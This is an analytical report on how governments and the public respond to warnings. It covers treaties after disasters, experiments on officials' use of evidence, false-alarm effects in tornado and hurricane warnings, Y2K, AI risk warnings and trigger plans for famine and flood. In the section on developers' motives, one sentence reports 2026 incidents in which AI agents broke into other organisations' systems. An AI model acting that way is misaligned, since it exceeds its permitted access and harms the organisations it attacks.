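A disaster or near-disaster can be a warning of something worse, and governments sometimes respond with a treaty. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

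Other shocks led to less international action. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to major reforms in the United States but no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Governments revised the International Health Regulations after SARS, but did not conclude a new binding agreement after the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013. COVID-19 led to a binding agreement in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate, does not include the United States and has no direct means of enforcement.

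Agreements seem to come faster when the harm crosses borders, its cause is clear, governments have compatible interests, a solution is available and a trusted institution already exists. Chernobyl met most of these conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the experts to draft the conventions, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Ozone depletion is a similar case. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. By the time scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had laid much of the diplomatic groundwork, and the chemical company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

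With five conditions and fewer than ten well-known cases, many explanations fit equally well. Fukushima may have produced no new treaty because less of its harm crossed borders, or because the 1986 conventions already covered part of the problem. A disaster is not always necessary for a treaty. Governments agreed to the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty without one, and a comparison that covers only what followed disasters would leave out both.

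### How many failures came after the warning

The Norwegian collection does not provide a firm count of failures to act, so the table gives a rough count based on 11 other failures. "Before" means that the main problem was detecting or analysing the threat, "between" means that it was passing on or combining what people knew, and "after" means that decision makers had a warning but did not respond adequately.

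| Failure | Main problem | Judgement based on | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Before | Dahl | After: commanders had a war warning |
| Israel, 1973 | Before | Agranat Commission | After: leaders were reluctant to mobilise |
| Embassy bombings, 1998 | Before | Dahl | None |
| United States, 2001 | Before | Dahl | After: Davis's view |
| Crimea, 2014 | After | Ikani | None |
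| US election, 2016 | Between | Ikani | After: officials debated without acting |
| UK, COVID-19 | Between | Ikani | After: The Cipher Brief's view |
| Israel, 2023 | Before | Shapira | None |
| NATO on Kabul, Ukraine and Niger | Between, in all three | Ikani's later study | After: some members believed the warnings |

On the main reading, five of the 11 failures came before the warning, five came between the warning and the decision, and one came after the decision. On other readings, as many as nine came after the warning. More cases would not settle this, because authors disagree about how to classify the same case. The Agranat Commission blamed analysts for the 1973 failure, whereas Ikani cites Handel's account that Israeli leaders had a warning but feared that mobilising would damage the economy and prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. The sample is also far from random, since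 all 11 cases are failures and six of the classifications rest on one scholar's work.

The common claim that most failures are failures to act is therefore possible but unproven. Failures between warning and decision deserve more attention than the claim gives them, because even a better forecast may not reach a leader who would have acted on it. To count the failures more reliably, researchers would have to start with the warnings instead of the disasters. They could take every warning an agency issued in a given period, record who received it and what they did, and only then find out which threats materialised.

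## Experiments on officials and voters who receive evidence and warnings

Experimenters can choose at random who receives information and compare what the two groups do, rather than working back from a disaster. They therefore don't have to guess how officials would have behaved without the information. Most of the officials in these experiments received research findings about routine policies, not warnings of attacks or epidemics, so the results are only indirect evidence about the gap between warning and response.

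### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors gathered in Brasília for training. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor showed an example letter and described trials in which such letters had led more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. About 32 per cent of the control group sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be from about zero to 21 points.

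Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across everyone invited was about four points. This smaller figure is more relevant to a forecaster deciding whether to send a warning, because some recipients will never read it.

The session also brought mayors' estimates of the letters' effect closer to the figure presented, along with the estimates of tax officials who had not attended. This suggests that the information spread within the municipal government. However, Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked equally well.

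In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give them up to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they offered tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it, although roughly a quarter did not change theirs at all. Many local leaders therefore want evidence and use it when they receive it.

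### American cities that ran their own trials

Evidence had much less influence in the United States. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. In a typical trial, a city department sent some residents a redesigned letter or email, for example about an unpaid fine, and counted how many responded. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested design in only 27 per cent of cases.

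| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the new design |
|---|---|
| Negative estimated effect | 25% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| City's contact was still there | 33% |
| City had not sent such a message before | 12% |
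| City already sent such a message | 67% |

Only the last comparison, between new and existing messages, is statistically significant. The team asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results. They expected this difference to be 11 points, but it was 55. Cities dropped almost all the new messages, including two that had raised the response by more than 20 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city first has to decide to send a message, which takes staff and a procedure, and then choose the wording. Cities that already sent a yearly letter had completed the first step, while those whose letter was created for the trial usually went back to sending nothing. Whether a department already had a letter was not random, so departments that had one may have differed in other ways. But the gap was just as large among trials within the same city, and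 it was as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper letters.

These failures came after the belief step of the eight-step chain. City staff had helped to design the trials, and 14 of the 15 contacts who described the results years later did so correctly. When the team asked officials what would help them adopt a successful design, the officials rated priority from decision makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One wrote that evaluation was an extra on top of people's regular jobs, and that employees neglected it if their manager did not expect it.

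Evidence did affect adoption once a routine existed. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90 per cent of the designs that showed a statistically significant benefit and 45 per cent of the others. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the earlier hospital example, in which accuracy was worth more when managers were more prepared to respond.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

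The two studies make different comparisons, which partly explains why the Brazilian one appears to show that evidence changes policy and the American one that routine determines it. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about the research with mayors who did not. All the American cities had results, so DellaVigna and colleagues could only compare cities with stronger results to cities with weaker ones. Learning that a policy exists and works may prompt some officials to try it, even if the size of the benefit makes little difference to them.

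Routine may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the Brazilian data with a model in which the session could persuade a municipality to start sending letters or to improve their content. They estimated a persuasion rate of 3.5 per cent when they assumed the same rate for all municipalities, and 42 per cent for those already sending letters when they allowed that group a separate rate. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 21 percentage points, and a different model also fits the data well. A 2019 study of development projects funded by the US government found that those using an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper, which would explain some of the difference.

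The American result is a reason for planners to choose better response over better forecasts. Adopting all the effective designs would have improved the average outcome by 2.7 percentage points, but the cities achieved only a third of that gain. More precise trials would have done little to recover the rest.

### How officials treat bad news and uncertainty

Officials may also misread the evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each gave probabilities for the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families whose children attend school. They then saw hypothetical results, which were randomly varied to be better or worse than they had expected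 and more or less precise.

Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. In one of the main comparisons, good news moved their estimates about 17 percentage points further towards the new result, although the difference was smaller and no longer significant without the people who had updated in unusual ways. Participants also paid too little attention to precision. In a simulation based on these biases, a typical participant who read six studies would expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when the correct estimate was 4.1. They would be 95 per cent sure that the effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the correct range was 3.2 points wide.

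If officials discount bad news about threats in the same way, they will underreact to warnings. But Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials. Their sample included many more people who held public office, but Vivalt and Coville controlled the news better, because they set the results at random. In Brazil, the larger studies had found smaller effects, so the disappointing results that officials received were often also the more reliable ones. Both experiments tested news about how well a programme works, not news about a danger.

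Vivalt and Coville also asked participants to divide real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, and later carried out one participant's choice. Results with wide margins of error led participants to spend less on aid and more on research. The share for cash payments fell by 8.4 percentage points, and the share for research rose by 5.7.

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numerical probabilities, and in 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. One fear is that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage leaders to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this by giving hypothetical decisions to 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. People who received numbers were instead less willing to support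 risky actions and more interested in gathering further information.

Such caution is useful when officials are considering a hostage rescue or a drone strike. It could do harm after a warning if officials see the defence as the risky action and wait for better evidence while the time to prepare runs out. Roulston and Smith's advice to publish probabilities and let users choose their own threshold for acting therefore works better if users choose it beforehand.

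When participants estimated probabilities themselves, stating them as numbers also made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. Brief training may correct this. In a later study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their assessments of uncertainty.

### Voters and the credit for prevention

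Elected officials also have to consider how voters will judge their spending. The best-known evidence comes from election records rather than an experiment. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. However, the government spent far less on preparedness than on relief, so any effect on votes would have been harder to detect. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

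In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that voters in Germany similarly rewarded disaster relief. They estimated that the government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote share in affected areas by about seven percentage points. A quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained in 2009.

Healy and Malhotra's title attributes the problem to short-sighted voters, but Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer another explanation in *Preventing Prevention* (2019). In their model, voters are rational but cannot tell whether a politician is spending on prevention because the danger is real or because of private motives. Reminders of the danger might help short-sighted voters, but voters who doubt a politician's motives would need an independent body they trust to confirm that the spending is necessary.

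Even well-informed voters may not give officials enough reason to prepare. Suppose a mayor can spend 10 units on a flood defence that lasts 20 years and prevents 80 units of damage in each flood. If the chance of a flood is 2 per cent a year, the defence prevents an average of 32 units of damage over its life, more than three times its cost. In the four years before the next election, however, it prevents an average of only 6.4 units. If voters blame the mayor for the full cost, a mayor who cares only about that election should not build the defence, even if voters also give full credit for the damage prevented by then.

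If the chance of a flood is 10 per cent a year, the defence averts an average of 32 units of damage before the election. The mayor then benefits if voters give credit for at least just under a third of that. The incentive to prepare is therefore weakest for the rarest threats, even when the defence is well worth building.

Voters are also unlikely to give a mayor full credit for building a flood defence. In most terms there is no flood, so they see only what the defence cost. If there is a flood and the defence holds, they see a high river and no damage, and may conclude that the defence was unnecessary. A mayor who built nothing can still win votes after a flood by handing out aid. Blame for leaving the town unprepared would give mayors a reason to build, but only if voters believe that the mayor should have foreseen the flood.

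Officials respond to more than elections. In Brazil, mayors who could not run again attended the session as often as other mayors and were not substantially less likely to adopt the tax reminder letters, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The letters also bring in money quickly, so they are a weak test of whether politicians will pay for a benefit that arrives after they leave office.

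### From routine policy to rare catastrophes

These experiments show where a response breaks down better than they show how often officials will respond to a warning of catastrophe. The American cities had cleared legal and political objections before each trial, and the new designs cost little. If the cities kept only 12 per cent of new messages under those conditions, an expensive defence that needs a new law and new staff would probably be adopted less often, given the same attention from leaders.

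A threat to thousands of lives might get more attention than a letter about unpaid fines, and city officials wanted priority from leaders more than any other help. But a severe threat does not always get priority, as Britain's neglect of the lessons of Exercise Alice showed. Evidence about rare events is also weaker, because nobody can run a trial of a pandemic or a war the way a city can test a letter on thousands of residents within months. The experiments on uncertainty suggest that officials will respond to weak evidence by asking for more research.

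The finding about existing routines is the most likely to apply to AI forecasts, because it concerns how organisations work rather than the content of the message. By analogy, a forecast should be easier to act on if the response is to tighten a safety test that an AI developer already runs before each release than if it is to create a new public agency.

None of these experiments gave officials a forecast of an AI threat. Among the earlier studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list, the closest in subject trained 301 Pakistani deputy ministers in AI and measured their support for using it in policy. A more direct test would give every official the same forecast of an AI-enabled attack on hospitals, and also give a randomly chosen half a prepared defence with a budget and a named office to carry it out. Comparing what the two groups had done a year later would show how much the lack of a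 ready response holds officials back.

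## False alarms, successful prevention and trust in the next warning

Roulston and Smith assumed that false alarms make people less willing to act on later warnings. Researchers have tried to measure this effect, mainly with weather warnings, which are frequent and easy to check against what happened.

### False alarms in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described early experiments on false alarms. He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled the threat and then threatened them again. Their hearts reacted less to the second threat than to the first. But Breznitz was measuring fear, and people who feel less afraid may still take precautions.

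LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, analysed the decisions of 354 students who managed an imaginary town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. Most of the students had a computer aid that recommended salting at a set chance of freezing, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent depending on the student. Half of those with an aid also saw the probability of freezing.

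The compliance score in the table compares how often students' choices matched the advice with how often the choices of students who never saw the advice would have matched it. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

| Aid's threshold | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
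| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Under Roulston and Smith's model, raising the warning threshold above 20 per cent should increase compliance, but when tested, raising it to 30 per cent had no significant effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Giving people the probability along with the advice helped more. At the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the expected cost of an average night from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for someone who always followed the advice.

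Students complied less both when false alarms were most frequent and when the aid missed most of the freezes. Yet they gave the 40 per cent aid their highest average rating for trust. Following that aid every night would have left them with nothing, while following the 20 per cent aid would have left them with $15,000. A forecaster who warns less often can therefore gain trust while giving worse advice. The experiment did not test what happens when false alarms are rare, because more than half the warnings were false even at the highest threshold. LeClerc and Joslyn later published this line of research in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015).

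*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a separate laboratory game in which flat recommendations to act were also less effective than probabilities, because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster had arrived at the recommendation did not appear to substitute for giving the probability.

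Probabilities can also discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was about 17 to 23 per cent, high enough to make salting worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature. The same could happen with warnings of catastrophes, because defending against a catastrophe is often justified even when its probability is low. LeClerc suggested also telling people how many times more likely than usual an event is, though he noted that such figures can make them overcautious.

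### Tornado and hurricane warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. However, casualties are only indirect evidence of whether people took shelter.

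For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what people had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Each additional percentage point in the ratio lowered the odds of acting by about 2 per cent. If two-thirds of residents would normally act, a ratio ten points higher would reduce that to about 62 per cent, a fall of about half a point for each point of false alarms. That is a quarter of the fall in Roulston and Smith's simplest model. The effect on taking shelter was stronger. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part.

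In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States online in 2016 and matched their answers to county records. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they had acted on a past warning. Residents who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

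Hurricane evacuations give people more time to decide, but leaving home for days is more disruptive than sheltering for a few minutes. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42 per cent of the South Carolina residents they interviewed had left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran. About three-quarters made the same choice both times, and only a few of those who said they would not leave in future blamed earlier false alarms.

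Fran was the stronger storm, so even more people might have left if Bertha had not been a false alarm. Residents also relied little on official advice. Only 6 to 8 per cent named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for the Weather Channel, a television station. Dow concluded that false alarms had little effect on decisions to evacuate, but that officials had lost much of their credibility. People who distrust officials may still respond to a threat if they can check it elsewhere, but checking is much harder when the evidence is secret.

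### Why the results differ

Two studies found no reliable link between the proportion of warnings that were false and the proportion people believed were false. Most of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought false alarms were rare, although more than half of the warnings in most of the counties studied were false. Residents surveyed by Lim and colleagues estimated, on average, that 39 per cent of warnings were false, when the actual figure was about 87 per cent. If false alarms do reduce response, people may be reacting to them without keeping count, for example because their neighbours have stopped taking shelter.

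The studies also measured different responses. Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent warning, while Lim and colleagues asked people to recall an earlier one and to say how they would react to a false alarm. Fifty-eight per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. Such answers are weak evidence of what people will do. Many also reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not come, and a model that counts only wasted effort omits these reactions.

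The reason for a false alarm may also matter. Hurricane evacuees could see on television that the storm had turned north, but the National Weather Service has no system for telling people that a tornado warning was false, or why. About 35 per cent of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning given without good cause, and a few said that forecasters had lied.

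False alarms from repeated malfunctions are harder to excuse. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, the evacuation siren went off by mistake several times. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody had followed him. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

The evidence suggests that false alarms can make people less likely to respond to later warnings, but usually by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. The risk is greatest when people receive only an instruction to act and cannot tell why earlier warnings were false.

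### The year 2000 computer problem

A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem.

Programmers had often stored years as two digits to save memory, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. This could have corrupted calculations of age, interest and benefits. The US Social Security Administration found the problem in 1989 and spent much of the next decade checking more than 30 million lines of code. Banks, airlines and power companies did similar work. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion.

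Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but some systems did fail. The US Defense Department could not process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. These failures show that the fault was real, but not that it would have caused a national disaster if organisations had repaired less.

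The US Senate committee on the Year 2000 computer problem titled its final report *Crisis Averted*. But the Australian economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 paper that much of the spending on the problem had been wasted. Countries such as Italy, and many small businesses, had done far less and had suffered few serious problems. He thought that organisations could have repaired many minor systems after they failed.

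Italy is an imperfect comparison, however, because its companies used software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere, and those that started late could copy methods that others had developed. Countries with fewer automated systems also faced less risk. The many faults that engineers found in testing do not prove that advance repair was worthwhile either, because staff might have corrected some of them within hours of a failure. Settling the dispute would have required leaving a random sample of comparable systems unrepaired. The answer probably varies by system, since repairing a national benefits programme in advance was much easier to justify than checking every office device.

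The quiet New Year therefore revealed little about the danger. Suppose an engineer thought the fault had a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster if nobody repaired it, and that repairs would prevent nine disasters in ten. After repairs and a quiet night, the engineer should still think there was a 47 per cent chance that the fault would have caused a disaster if left alone. If nobody had made repairs, the same quiet night would have shown that the fault did not cause one.

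### Three explanations for a quiet outcome

When a predicted harm does not happen, there are at least three possible explanations, each with different implications for the next warning.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was wrong | The harm did not occur even where nobody defended against it, or the predicted cause did not work as described | Trust in the forecaster |
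| The warning was right about an unlikely event | Over many warnings, events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply | Nothing |
| The warning led people to prevent the harm | The defence stopped real faults or attacks, or similar places without it suffered harm | Nothing, and the defence should usually stay |

Roulston and Smith point out that even perfect probability forecasts would be followed by apparent false alarms. If a danger has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, there is a 36 per cent chance that it will not occur in 20 years. A long quiet period is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster exaggerated a rare threat or prevented it.

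### The record of AI warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce spam, impersonate others or spread false news. It then released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates had already published their own version in August. No wave of misuse followed the full release, and prevention cannot explain this, because anyone could then download the model. OpenAI had presented the delay partly as an experiment in responsible publication, so it had not claimed to be certain, but its fears about this model seem to have been exaggerated or at least premature.

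The broader warning, that people would use text generators to deceive, was more accurate. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its models. It had seen no sign that its services had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences.

AI's measured effect on the 2024 elections was also smaller than feared. In January that year, respondents to the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and the forum's report named AI as a reason. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London later counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no evidence that AI had measurably changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined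 78 election deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made with AI, and found that half were not meant to deceive.

Prevention may have helped a little. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the US election. But anyone determined to deceive voters could use less restricted AI tools or ordinary editing software. Small effects on votes are also hard to detect, so the evidence weighs more against predictions of widespread disruption than against predictions of smaller effects.

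Warnings about biological weapons are harder to judge. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. No such attack was publicly known by July 2026. But Amodei was describing what people might be able to do, so the absence of an attack does not show whether he was right.

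A randomised trial published in 2026 tested ability more directly. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted laboratory tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Among those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. This is evidence that those models did not give beginners a large advantage. But only four or five people in each group succeeded, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six. The trial also did not include trained biologists or the more capable models released since.

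Forecasters have made the opposite error with AI, underestimating how fast it would improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

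Forecasters can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate the harm it will cause. A model can pass a difficult test years earlier than predicted without causing the harm that people feared, because an attack also requires someone with the intention, materials and practical skill to carry it out. People who discount every AI warning because predictions of harm to the 2024 elections were exaggerated would also discount forecasts of capability, which have often been too low.

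### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, since calling a product too dangerous to release also makes it sound impressive. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available AI models. Strict regulation could benefit companies that can afford to comply with it.

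The main reply is that people with much less to sell give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Some warnings also lose developers money or damage their reputations. Developers had little to gain commercially, for example, from the 2026 incidents in which their own AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

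The motive still matters when weighing a warning as evidence. If a company would call its model dangerous whether or not it was, the description is not evidence of danger. It is stronger evidence if the company also delays a profitable release, or lets independent testers examine the model and publish what they find. But companies that sell AI also have a reason to play down its defects. A regulator who assumes that developers always exaggerate could miss cases where they have said too little.

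### How forecasters can protect their credibility

Stating a probability lets listeners tell an unlikely danger from one the forecaster expects. The laboratory results suggest adding a recommendation, particularly where a defence is worthwhile at a low probability. A warning such as "There is a 5 per cent chance of this attack within a year, and hospitals should prepare at anything above 2 per cent" is harder to mistake for a prediction that the attack will happen. Hospitals with different costs can still set their own thresholds.

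A warning also needs an expiry date. Amodei's claim could be reviewed because he gave a period of two to three years, whereas a warning that AI could "soon" cause a disaster can be repeated indefinitely. If the date arrives and the harm has not occurred, the forecaster should withdraw the warning or renew it with reasons, and say which of the three explanations best fits the outcome. Doing so might also reduce the suspicion that Trainor and colleagues found among people who thought warnings had been unjustified.

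Published scores make it harder to remember only the successes or only the failures. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01, while one who gave it 90 per cent scores 0.81. The record should include events that came without a warning, since otherwise forecasters could improve their apparent accuracy by making fewer forecasts. Catastrophes are too rare for their scores alone to be much use, so forecasters also need to predict more frequent steps towards them, such as whether a model will pass a specified laboratory test by a given date.

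Near-miss reports can provide evidence of danger before a disaster. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, the US space agency. AI developers could similarly report attacks that a safeguard stopped, or dangerous behaviour that staff caught in testing. But a near miss can also reassure people. In experiments on hurricane decisions published in 2011, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who knew of earlier storms that had done no damage were less inclined to protect themselves, unless the account emphasised how easily the damage could have happened. A useful report therefore explains what stopped the harm and whether it was a planned defence or luck.

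## Trials and records of actions triggered by a forecast

Aid agencies often cite the 2011 famine in Somalia as a reason to agree on a response before a warning arrives. In August 2010 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, forecast poor rains. *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (Center for Global Development, 2011) quotes its warning that herding families in southern and central Somalia, where little aid was likely, would probably become "extremely food insecure". According to its own review, *When early warning is not enough* (2012), FEWS NET warned specifically of famine in March 2011. GlobalPost (2017) reports that donor governments did almost nothing until the UN declared a famine that July. About 258,000 people probably died between October 2010 and April 2012, and *Another Somalian Famine* (IPS, 2017) reports that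 half of them were under five.

Donors were in effect waiting for the famine declaration before they paid. But the UN declares a famine only when at least 30 per cent of people in an area are acutely malnourished, a fifth of households face extreme food shortages and two in every 10,000 people are dying each day, or 200 a day in a region of a million. FEWS NET (2012) analysed surveys from 16 places in southern Somalia and found that 11 had passed the malnutrition threshold and five the threshold for deaths.

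Slow donors were only part of the problem. Daniel Maxwell, a famine researcher interviewed in Tufts Now's *Unnatural Disaster*, points out that al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of the area, had driven out major aid agencies. Agencies were also wary of any aid reaching al-Shabaab because it was listed as a terrorist organisation. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* names five conditions for a timely response that were missing: presence, access, funding, operational capacity and legal protection. Releasing money automatically would have supplied only the funding. However, al-Shabaab cannot explain all of the delay, because the same drought also caused an emergency elsewhere in the Horn of Africa. Chatham House, a London research institute, found in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* that donors and agencies ignored the warnings there too, and that such delays had been typical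 for three decades.

*A Dangerous Delay* (2012), by Save the Children and Oxfam, blamed delay on a culture of risk aversion among donors and aid agencies. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts an agreed action when it is met. It counters risk aversion by making action the default. Officials argue about the evidence and the cost before the season begins, and if the condition is then met, somebody has to justify withholding the money.

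### The parts of a trigger plan

In 2015, the Bangladesh Red Crescent began using forecasts to trigger action on river floods, and in 2020 the UN tried a larger plan. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) describes how the UN plan worked. The table divides the plan into six parts.

| Part | What people settle in advance | UN flood plan, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure, and where | Forecast flow and water level at Bahadurabad, a station on the Jamuna River |
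| Threshold | The value that starts the action | Readiness: a chance above 50% that flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. Activation: forecast water level 0.85 metres above the official danger level |
| Decision maker | Who confirms that the indicator has reached the threshold | A monitoring team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent |
| Action | Who then does what | At readiness, agencies check lists of recipients; at activation, they send cash |
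| Money | Which fund pays | The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, with approval letters already written |
| Stopping rule | When the action ends | No cash unless the forecast reaches the second threshold, and one payment per household |

Planners based the activation threshold on the water level at which a flood becomes unusually harmful. When the river rises one metre above the danger level, which happens about once in ten years, water covers the floors of typical houses and families start to leave. The five-day forecast was usually wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so planners set the threshold 15 centimetres below the one-metre mark to reduce the risk of missing a severe flood.

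The monitoring team logged the forecasts twice a day and announced a trigger by email and WhatsApp. The UN's senior official in Bangladesh could then call a meeting, but agencies could start work immediately without waiting for one.

The ten-day readiness forecast was fairly unreliable. Hassan checked it against records from 1987 onwards and found that it would have reached the threshold five times. The river rose to the activation level after only two of those. It also reached that level three times without a readiness trigger, although in those cases the plan would still have released the money on the five-day forecast.

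A readiness trigger that is wrong three times in five can still be worth using because preparing costs little compared with the loss it can avert. For example, if preparing costs 2 units and averts 10 units of loss when a severe flood follows, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flood is above 20 per cent. If sending cash costs 20 units and averts 30, it is worthwhile only above 67 per cent, so the cash should wait for the better forecast. Dividing the response into two steps is one way to follow Wohlstetter's advice to prepare actions suited to ambiguous signals.

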